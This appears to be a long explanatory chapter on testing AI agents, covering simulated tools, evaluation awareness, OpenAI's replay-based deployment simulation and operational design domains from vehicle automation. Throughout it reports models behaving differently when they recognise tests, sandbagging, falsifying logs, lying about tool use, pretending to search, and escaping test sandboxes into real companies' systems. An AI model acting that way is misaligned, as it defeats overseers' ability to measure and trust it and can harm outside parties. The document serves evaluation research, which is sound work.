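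Developers have tried several ways to make simulated tools' replies more reliable. In *ParaAgent* (2026), fixed rules first check that the tool exists and that the call is complete. A model trained on 241,949 real requests and responses then writes the reply, and a store of earlier responses answers repeated calls. *SynthTools* (2025) gives the simulator a description of the current state, and reports checking some of the responses by hand and thousands more with a second language model. These checks mostly concern the replies, so a judge that sees only a plausible confirmation may not notice that the underlying balance never changed.

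Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *EnvSimBench*. They took 400 tool calls from 167 simulated environments, such as a system for managing investment funds, and ran the real code to find out what each call returned and which stored values it changed. Seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then had to predict both, given the tool's code and the complete state before the call.

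| Changes that the call makes to the stored state | Number of calls | Calls for which the model predicted the new state exactly (range across the seven models) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% |

The last row is not consistently worse than the third because some calls with many changes are repetitive, such as marking every item in a list as read, and so are easier to predict. Overall, the models predicted the right state for 10% to 23% of the calls that changed anything. For four of the models, when a call made at least three changes and the model got the new state wrong, its reply was still exactly right in 50% to 64% of cases. In the payroll sandbox, the assistant would receive a perfect confirmation of a payment while the balance, the tax total or the employee's record was wrong, and neither the assistant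 nor a tester reading the conversation would notice at the time.

These percentages overstate the problem in some ways. Liu and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if any stored value differed, even a timestamp that no one could know without running the code. The main results come from models that were not allowed to reason step by step, and newer models may do better. Some of the groups are also small. But the models had the tool's code and an exact description of the current state, and an error on one call did not carry over to the next. A simulator that works from a description and a shortened history has a harder task. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task reached 45.3% over all 400 calls, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven, but it was also nearly always wrong when a call made five or more changes.

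Whether a simulator's errors matter depends on the claim being tested. If the question is whether the assistant will try to pay someone without approval, one attempt is enough to show that it will, and an incorrect balance later does not matter. If the question is whether the accounts are correct at the end of the month, a simulator that loses track of the balance can make a good assistant fail or a bad one pass. In that case, an ordinary program should store the balances, and the language model can write the emails from employees.

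Imitated tools let testers produce rare conditions easily. The Qwen Team trained a model on more than 10 million recorded interactions to imitate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. In one example, the model is instructed to simulate a computer with too little disk space, so that an installation fails halfway through. A payroll tester could ask for a bank that accepts a payment and then loses the connection. This improves coverage but may make the test less faithful to real conditions. The Qwen Team reports that agents trained partly in such simulations did better than agents trained only in real environments. This is good evidence that the simulations are useful for training, but weaker evidence that they are accurate enough for testing. An agent can learn a useful habit from an inaccurate simulation of a bank, while a test that uses the same simulation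 may give the wrong result.

### Realism against containment

For every outside service an assistant uses, the tester must choose between connecting it and imitating it. A live connection to a bank gives correct balances and genuine delays, but the assistant could make a real payment through it. An imitation cannot move money, but its errors become part of the test, and a crude one may help a model recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI, which simulates tools with a language model in some of its tests, explains in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that reconstructing the exact state of outside systems is often impractical. It adds that letting an unreleased model act on live systems would defeat the purpose, because the harm the test is meant to predict could happen during the test.

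In 2026 Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that models under test had crossed the intended boundary and entered the systems of real organisations, as Pardesi and Dey reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). According to NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests*, Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need to be as secure as any other system in which its models run.

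Testers can reduce the conflict by using more than one sandbox. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends one to test whether an agent attempts unsafe actions and another to test whether someone can induce it to get around its restrictions. The first can use simulated tools because it only has to detect attempts. The second needs the real permission system, but testers can use that system to protect an account with nothing valuable in it.

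Singh and colleagues describe testing in stages. Each stage replaces one assumption with something real and adds protection against the risk this creates. The payroll office could begin with invented employees and a stand-in bank. It could then give the assistant last year's actual timesheets, still without a bank connection. This would test whether the invented timesheets were realistic, but it would expose private data to the assistant. After that, the assistant might pay ten volunteers from a separate account that holds only their wages for one month, with a clerk approving each payment.

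This last stage is the only one in which permission limits restrain the assistant on a real account, so only it provides evidence on the dimension that was Absent in the WebArena example. It is also by far the smallest test. Ten volunteers paid monthly receive 120 payments in a year, and if all are correct, the office can conclude at best that the failure rate is below about 2.5%. The office could run millions of payments through the stand-in bank in the same year, but those would not show whether the real bank behaves the same way.

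## Test recognition and tests built from real use

A million correct payments through a stand-in bank are weak evidence of how an assistant will handle real payments if it could tell that the bank was fake. It might notice that the bank confirms every payment instantly, or that all the invented employees share a birthday. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that someone is testing it.

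A model that recognizes it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose the payroll assistant never makes an unapproved payment when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of the 2,000 simulated pay runs. Only the other 20 runs are evidence of what it does when it believes the money is real. By the formula for clean tests, 20 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 14%. The tester can't tell which 20 runs these were, so will report a limit of 0.15%, calculated from all 2,000.

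*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to behave differently in tests than in real use, so that they could study this behavior. They trained it to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in real use. It also learned to treat any contact with a certain fictional company as a test. When the researchers altered its internal activity to make it act as if in real use, it wrote fewer type hints.

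For models that nobody trained to do this, the evidence is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But in a study of 25 models cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), only five changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% when they judged that their answers were observed. Another group added remarks about being tested to the written reasoning of open-weight models, or deleted them, and the answers hardly changed. A model can also recognise tests well without acting on it. Based on eight experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless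 they specify which aspect of awareness they measure. A tester therefore can't assume that a test's results are wrong because the model recognised it, but needs some other reason to trust them.

### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to measure test recognition is to ask the model. Li and colleagues showed twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Because the wording of the question matters, they wrote 20 versions and used a fifth of the data to choose up to five that worked best for each model. They report AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's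 older ones.

Li and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on recognition, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unprompted. The bound holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Asking afterwards also doesn't reveal whether a model recognised the test while it was doing the task.

To estimate how often a model recognises tests, researchers read its written reasoning, or chain of thought, and count the cases where it mentions being in a test. This gives a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in safety tests during a part of OpenAI's o3 training that was meant to improve the model's abilities and contained no safety tests. The remarks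 also influenced how often o3 misbehaved, and not always for the better. A model may correctly recognise a safety test and still wrongly conclude that the examiner wants obedience regardless of the consequences.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the story of the scenario. In a scenario where a model can falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the end of this training and the release of o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to keep honest logs for good reasons or learned to leave its thoughts about oversight out of its written reasoning.

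The problem has grown with newer models. The AI news site Transformer reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it wrote down less of its reasoning. According to Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests of Astra "somewhat useless". OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for Astra that evaluation awareness limits what the results can show.

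### Suspicious tasks and unrealistic environments

A test can look like a test because its environment is unrealistic, as when a simulated file system returns files that are too tidy. Even in a perfect environment, the task itself may be suspicious, as when a payroll assistant happens to find proof of fraud and an open line to a journalist. Better engineering can fix the environment but does little to make the task less suspicious.

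The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, separated the two causes in a case study published in April 2026. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research if they worked as research assistants inside an AI company.

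Their simulation builds on Petri, a program in which one language model plays the user and invents the tool responses for the model under test. They found that Petri on its own often produced suspiciously convenient tools and users who did not act like real people. So they recorded the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sends to Anthropic's servers, used them to work out its tools and usual behavior, and built an imitation of it.

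For comparison, the researchers used real Claude Code sessions from their own organisation's staff. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the simulator then ran the same tasks again. This produced pairs of transcripts with similar tasks but different environments, so any sign that a transcript was simulated had to come from the environment. Three Claude models then compared two transcripts at a time and picked the one more likely to be a test.

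| The two transcripts | Main difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A real session and a simulated session on ordinary tasks | Environment | Most models did worse than chance; the best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time |
| A sabotage scenario in the original Petri and one in the improved simulator | Environment | Sonnet 4.5 picked the original Petri as more test-like 74% of the time |
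| A real session and a simulated sabotage scenario | Environment and task | All the models usually picked the sabotage scenario |

On ordinary tasks, the models could hardly tell the imitation sessions from real ones. This result calls for caution because the real sessions came from an organisation whose staff test AI models, so some of the real work may itself have looked like a test. Accuracy far below 50% would also not show that two sets are alike, because a model can detect a difference but misjudge which set is real.

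In the sabotage scenarios, the models' explanations often mentioned the high stakes and sensitivity of the situation. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that recognition in open-weight models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but all those in a sample reviewed by people were false alarms. But Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it, and the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%, respectively. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its full reasoning. They accept that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody would catch it, and that these scenarios could not rule this out.

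They also argue that test recognition caused by the task does less harm if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. This is right, but it also means the model can mistake real requests for tests. If a manager really does ask the payroll assistant at midnight to send a large bonus to a new account, the assistant may think it is being tested. An assistant that takes more risks when it thinks the money is imaginary will then take them with real money.

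### Replaying real conversations

A tester can avoid implausible tasks by drawing tasks from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use an unreleased model to replay old conversations. This method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest. The part they keep is called the prefix.
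2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, write a fixed instruction for grading each kind, and count. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

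Suppose a mother told the old model that her son weighs 44 pounds, asked about his fever, and then asked how much medicine to give him. The new model receives the whole exchange and answers only the last question. She never sees the new answer, so a wrong dose harms no one. She asked because she needed to know, so her question contains few signs of a test.

If people keep using the assistant as before, the prefixes form a representative test set. The sample already reflects which environments occur and how often, so testers don't have to list them or estimate their frequencies.

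The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, with four versions of GPT-5: the original, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using GPT-5 as the grader. Eleven concerned content, such as sexual material or help with violence. The other nine included inventing facts, lying about tool use and stating in the reasoning that the conversation was a test.

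*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the method, examines whether replayed conversations look like tests. When asked to label transcripts, GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, often because of plain clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It gave the same label to 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ones. Many of the real conversations it labelled as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from the traditional safety tests and in 0.12% of real conversations, and the rate in replays was close to that in real conversations.

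This is strong evidence that replays contain far fewer clues than ordinary tests. However, it comes from the most favourable case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. In an actual forecast, the new model continues conversations in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a transcript affects how test-like it looks, even after another model rewrites the last nine messages. They compared models from different companies, and two versions of GPT-5 probably differ less. Still, a future model might learn to notice that the earlier replies attributed to it are not in its style.

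### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first uses the "challenging prompts" in its usual safety tests, which are real messages chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. If a new model does worse on these than the old one, one might expect it to do worse in use. The second method is to assume that every rate will stay the same.

In the most quoted result, deployment simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 (54%) for challenging prompts. The cases come from three releases and cover only kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Both methods were right in seven cases and wrong in one, so the difference comes from the other five. Three of those five concern extremist content, where every model had a perfect score on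 the challenging prompts, so that method predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and challenging prompts in 7. Counting changes of every size, the figures are 20 and 16 out of 27.

The forecasts were often close to the actual rates. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a misbehaviour with an actual rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000. Forecast and actual rates for the three releases had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, though much of that correlation arises because common misbehaviours stay common and rare ones stay rare.

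A harder comparison is with the assumption that nothing changes. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
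| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. But it also predicted that the rate of invented facts would fall by more than half, and that rate rose. The forecast implied that calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, would almost vanish, but it became three times as common. The forecast here was too low by a factor of 21. For an assistant that answers 100 million requests a day, it would predict 1,700 cases a day when the actual number was 35,200.

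To compare the methods over all 20 kinds, the researchers had chosen a score in advance. If a method forecasts a rate p, and K of N real replies show the misbehaviour, the score is

L = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, because it means the forecast made the actual outcome less surprising. Deployment simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse than that of a forecast that assumed unchanged rates (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). The score gives most weight to common misbehaviours. The gain on lying about tools and the loss on inventing facts almost cancel. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining loss, but leaving it out would not have put deployment simulation ahead.

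Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many respects, which made "no change" a good guess. Deployment simulation was closer to the truth than that guess for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer deciding on a release. But the developer learns which rates have changed only after the release, so it can't limit its trust in the method to those cases.

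The study gives better support for using replays to discover new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automatic search would have found it before release, although the old conversations contained no example of it. But this is a retrospective finding about a single, fairly common misbehaviour. The study found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Its stated detection limit of about 3 in 100,000 assumes that the search never misses a problem with at least ten examples in the sample.

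Agreement between forecast and outcome is also limited evidence that the forecast was accurate, because the same graders measured both. If a grader can't detect doses wrongly calculated from a weight in pounds, it will miss them both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

### Two sources of error

A replay can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions under which the model really runs. To tell these apart, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 a second time after its release, now on prefixes from its own real conversations. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) the real rate. Then

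r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the total error. The first factor on the right is the error from the change in conversations, since the model and the replay conditions are the same in both. The second is the error from the replay conditions, since the conversations now come from the right model. The two errors can cancel, so if the first factor is 2 and the second is 0.5, the forecast is exactly right by luck.

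Most of the largest errors came from the replay conditions. With perfect conditions, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they ran the model through different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT, and say they have since corrected this. This is encouraging for the method, because an engineering mistake is easier to fix than a change in what people ask. But the result also depends on how quickly conversations change between releases. The study covers a few months in which people used ChatGPT in much the same way, and the error from changes in conversations could be much larger after the release of a model that people use differently.

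Rates also changed while the model stayed the same. For the typical misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Some of this weekly variation came from OpenAI adjusting its standing instructions for the model. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, although a short window may miss seasonal uses, such as questions about tax returns.

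### Replaying an agent's work

Replaying is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files it read may no longer exist when the session is replayed. OpenAI could not let an unreleased model act on live systems, for the containment reasons already described, so it had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools. The trial used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent.

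The researchers gave the imitator four aids. It could see the original session, so an identical call got the same response, including any network failure. It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time and could run commands on it. It could look up real responses to similar calls in other sessions, and it had read-only access to network services.

Another GPT-5.4 judge tested realism. It saw the beginning of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it also misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions.

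This is much better than an imitator that works from a tool's description alone, but the judge and the imitator were the same model, and a stronger judge might notice more. Plausible responses can also hide a wrong state, as Liu and colleagues found when models returned perfect confirmations while getting the stored values wrong. The original session helps less when the new model tries something its predecessor never tried, because the imitator has less to copy, and new dangers are most likely to appear in those cases.

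### Public conversations as a substitute

The study used conversations that only OpenAI has, so a regulator or university that wanted to repeat it would need another source. The researchers therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations to forecast how often problems would occur in real use. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ninety-five percent of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real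 rate, which is close enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but rarely close enough to show that a problem is getting worse. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the WildChat replays at a rate similar to that in real use.

WildChat fails as a substitute where use has changed most. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An inspector using WildChat could learn something about how the model behaves in chat, but very little about how it handles work such as payroll.

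Outsiders also don't have access to the model's full reasoning, which helps a grader decide whether a false statement was a lie. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average forecast error for misbehaviours of this kind only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, though forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models also included in an earlier ranking based on Petri, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. They are unsure why tests designed to provoke serious misconduct should agree with everyday chat from 2023, and suggest that both may mostly measure ordinary faults such as overconfidence. The judge was an OpenAI model, and they concede that it may have been "marking its own homework". Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3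 is also an OpenAI model.

### What old conversations leave out

A replay can only reveal failures that some old conversation provokes. If OpenAI connects ChatGPT to people's bank accounts next month, no conversation from this month will show it making a payment. Old conversations also lack uses that only a better model makes possible. Few people would have asked an early chatbot to run their payroll, so replaying its conversations would reveal little about the risks of letting a newer model do it. Each replay also covers a single reply, so it may miss what happens when a user and a new model influence each other over many turns. In early trials, though, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

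Replays also miss most rare failures. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a tester would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance. OpenAI estimates that the lowest failure rate its experiments could practically detect is about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous kinds of conversation more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose all catastrophic replies occur in the 1% of conversations that concern doses of medicine, and that 1 in 100,000 of those conversations contains one. A tester who samples a million of them should see about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1 in 10,000. The tester then divides the measured rate by 100 to get the rate over all conversations. But someone must already suspect that the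 danger lies in doses, and random sampling was supposed to work without that knowledge.

OpenAI chose the categories, held the data, graded the replies and reported the results of its own method. It publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests, which left less room for choices that would make the method look better. The first forecasts date from 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, OpenAI improved the method and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

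The team later corrected two mistakes that had favoured its method. One was a rate for invented facts, copied as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting it removed an apparent, though statistically unconvincing, advantage over assuming unchanged rates. The other correction strengthened the challenging prompts, and the researchers no longer regard the method's advantage over them as confirmed. Disclosing these mistakes makes the paper more credible. The public accounts were less complete. OpenAI's announcement compares the method with unchanged rates only for misbehaviours that changed by at least 1.5 times, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and the 54% without mentioning unchanged rates.

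The study also left out most of the workplaces where a mistake would be serious. Its forecasts exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and all use of the models through other companies' applications. A hospital pharmacy or payroll office that builds on a model would normally fall into one of these groups. However, the hospital could use its own records to replay last month's questions from pharmacists whenever the developer offers a new version. It would need permission to use the records and a pharmacist to check the answers. If a month's 5,000 questions produced no dangerous answers, the hospital could conclude that the rate of dangerous answers to such questions is below about 6 in 10,000.

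## Declaring the conditions of operation in advance

A hospital that replays last month's questions learns little about how the assistant will behave once a children's ward starts using it or someone connects it to the ordering system. Makers of automated vehicles deal with such changes by declaring in advance where and when a vehicle may drive itself. Outside those conditions, the vehicle must stop or hand over control. Engineers call this declaration an operational design domain (ODD), as with the railway camera.

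### Roads, weather and traffic

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), usually called J3016, by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. An ODD consists of the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed. It can restrict the place, the time of day, the weather, and what must or must not be present on the road. For example, a truck's ODD might limit it to carrying parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and only along a prescribed route. A new edition of J3016 replaced this one in April 2021 but kept the basic framework of six levels, from 0 to 5 (Open Road Law Blog, *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity*, 2021).

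At levels 1 and 2, a driver supervises the system throughout. A level 3 system does all the driving within its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. A level 4 system doesn't need a person on standby, and a level 5 system also has no ODD limits, so it can drive wherever a human driver could.

*Road Vehicles* (2023), standard 34503 from the International Organization for Standardization, lists attributes that a maker can use to write an ODD. The table shows the three main groups of attributes, with invented entries for a shuttle bus that carries patients around a hospital site.

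| Group | Attributes on ISO's list | Entries for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, lanes, signs, road edges and surfaces, junctions, temporary structures | The paved ring road and its two roundabouts; no roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light, data connection | Daylight; rain up to 2.5 mm an hour; no snow; a working connection |
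| Dynamic elements | Other road users, the vehicle itself | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians; shuttle speed up to 15 miles per hour |

ISO wants the boundaries of the operating conditions to be objective. "Rain up to 2.5 mm an hour" is objective, but "light rain" would leave the maker and the hospital to argue after an accident about whether the limit had been exceeded.

An ODD describes conditions but not events, so testers have to add those. They pick some conditions from the ODD, choose a manoeuvre for the vehicle and decide what the other road users do. For the shuttle, the scenario might be a left turn at the second roundabout, in rain of 2 mm an hour, behind a cyclist who brakes suddenly. The testers then set exact speeds and distances so that they can run the scenario. They also run scenarios at and beyond the ODD's boundary, for example in rain of 10 mm an hour, to check that the shuttle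 does not drive. Comparing the whole set of scenarios with the ODD shows which declared conditions they have not tested.

Conditions at the real site may differ from those declared. ISO uses the term "target operational domain" for the conditions in which people expect a vehicle to work. If it snows on four days a year, snow is in the target domain but outside the shuttle's ODD, and the hospital needs another way to move patients on those days. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD will cover everything that can occur in the target domain, so it asks for vehicles that can fall back safely when they leave their ODD.

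### Leaving the declared conditions

Under the University of York's guidance *Defining the operating environment*, the maker should demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the declared conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A maker who can't demonstrate safety within the conditions may have to narrow them.

To detect an exit, the vehicle must continuously compare actual conditions with the ODD. According to EVKX's *Operational Design Domain*, a page on a vehicle website, the evidence can include location, weather data, lane-marking quality and sensor state. The vehicle also needs a margin so that it reacts before conditions become unsafe. In an example from Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, a vehicle that leaves its ODD drives to a nearby roadside parking area and waits for instructions.

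The next step depends on the level of automation. A level 3 system sends a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 140 metres in five seconds. SAE International expects this person to notice the request but not to watch the road, just as people notice a fire alarm without watching it. A level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. For example, after a failure in a city centre, it might switch on its hazard lights, park at the side of the road and call for help.

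SAE International treats driving and falling back as separate abilities because a system can have one without the other, so testers have to test both. ISO's standard doesn't cover how to monitor the attributes of an operational design domain, so two vehicles with the same written domain may differ greatly in how soon they detect they have left it.

### Adding frequencies to the list

An ODD for a railway camera can allow both fog and sharp curves without specifying how often a train meets either. Wiesbrock adds this information in a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ontology is a structured description of the things in an environment, their properties and their relations. Wiesbrock's ontology is the railway description introduced earlier, with every property sorted into a few classes.

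The engineer first enters each class's marginal frequency, which is how often it occurs overall. In Wiesbrock's example, 10% of lines are urban and 40% are freight, each season has a probability of 25%, and a curve is equally likely to bend left or right. Much of this information is available from weather services and railway institutes.

If a computer drew each property independently, it would produce some absurd scenes. Suppose that 5% of scenes have snow and 30% are cold. Independent draws would put snow in warm weather in 3.5% of scenes. The engineer therefore adds the rule that it never snows when it is warm, and an algorithm works out combined frequencies that respect both the rule and the original figures:

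| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

It now snows in one in six cold scenes. If the engineer had entered 3% for cold weather, no table could have satisfied the rule, which would have revealed a mistake in the figures.

Other relations are looser. High-speed lines tend to have gentler curves than urban ones, but not always. The engineer puts the line categories and the curve classes in order, and writes a function F that gives the curve class to expect for each category. Of all the combined frequencies p(i, j) that preserve the marginal frequencies, the algorithm chooses those that minimise

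Σ |j − F(i)| · p(i, j)

where i is the category of line and j is the class of curve. In words, it keeps scenes as close to the stated relation as the marginal frequencies allow. The engineer can then add noise, so that a high-speed line occasionally gets a sharp curve. This saves the engineer from entering a probability for every combination, and the computer can redo the calculation whenever someone splits a class.

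The drawback is that marginal frequencies don't determine how often two conditions occur together. If 2% of scenes have fog and 10% have a sharp curve, foggy curves could make up anywhere from 0% to 2% of scenes. If a detector fails only on foggy curves, its measured failure rate would depend entirely on the relation the engineer specified between fog and curves. Wiesbrock points out that engineers can check such relations against data, but they will have few records of rare combinations.

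With the frequencies in place, a computer can generate test cases:

1. It draws a season, a time of day and the weather.
2. It draws a category of line and three to seven sections of track, each with a class of length and curvature and a direction.
3. It places signals, crossing roads, stations and woods along the track, and adds a train and cars, each with a class of speed.
4. It replaces every class with an exact number. For instance, a "fast" vehicle, between 50 and 150 km/h, might get a speed of 87 km/h.
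5. A simulator turns the description into images, and the detector looks for obstacles in them.

Wiesbrock also gives a rule for when to stop. To estimate a failure rate of about p to within d either way, the tester needs

n = (z / d)² · p

scenes, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose the detector may fail in at most 1 scene in 1,000, and the tester expects it to fail in 1 in 2,000. With d set at 0.4 per 1,000, the formula gives about 12,000 scenes. The detector passes if its measured failure rate is below 0.6 per 1,000. Because the tester fixes the number beforehand, nobody can end the test at a lucky moment.

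The formula is a rough approximation when there are few failures, and in this example the tester would expect only six. An exact calculation for six failures gives an upper end of the interval of about 1.09 per 1,000, slightly above the customer's limit, so a careful tester would run more scenes.

The same model can serve as the requirements document. Wiesbrock observes that conventional requirements are hard to write for a system that learns from examples, and suggests starting from the test. A railway company could then ask for a detector that fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenes in the environment the model describes, and for evidence at a stated level of confidence. In the relation K, S ⊢ R, the model supplies K and adds frequencies to it. Drawings of sampled scenes let the company's staff check the model without reading mathematics, and someone who knows the line might notice that the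 scenes never contain a level crossing at night. But if the model leaves out people lying on the track because everyone forgot about them, a detector can meet the requirement and still miss all of them.

The method has been tested little in practice. Wiesbrock describes the model from his research project as rudimentary. In the published example, cars drive at constant speed and don't slow down before a crossing. He leaves a detailed trial and a comparison with conventional methods to later work, so it is still unknown how closely a failure rate measured this way would match the rate on a real line.

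### An operational design domain for the pharmacy assistant

A general-purpose model resembles a level 5 vehicle, because its developer lets people use it almost anywhere. ISO's standard mainly concerns levels 3 and 4, since an unlimited ODD leaves little to specify. A single deployment of the model is more like a level 3 or 4 vehicle, and a hospital can write an ODD for it. A first draft for the pharmacy might look like this:

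| Attribute | Declared condition | What software can check during use | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Pharmacists logged in on hospital computers | The account and the computer | Who is typing |
| Languages | English | The main language of a message | Whether the assistant understands a ward's private abbreviations |
| Data sources | The patient record and the current drug list | The version of the list; whether the record has a weight | Whether the weight is right |
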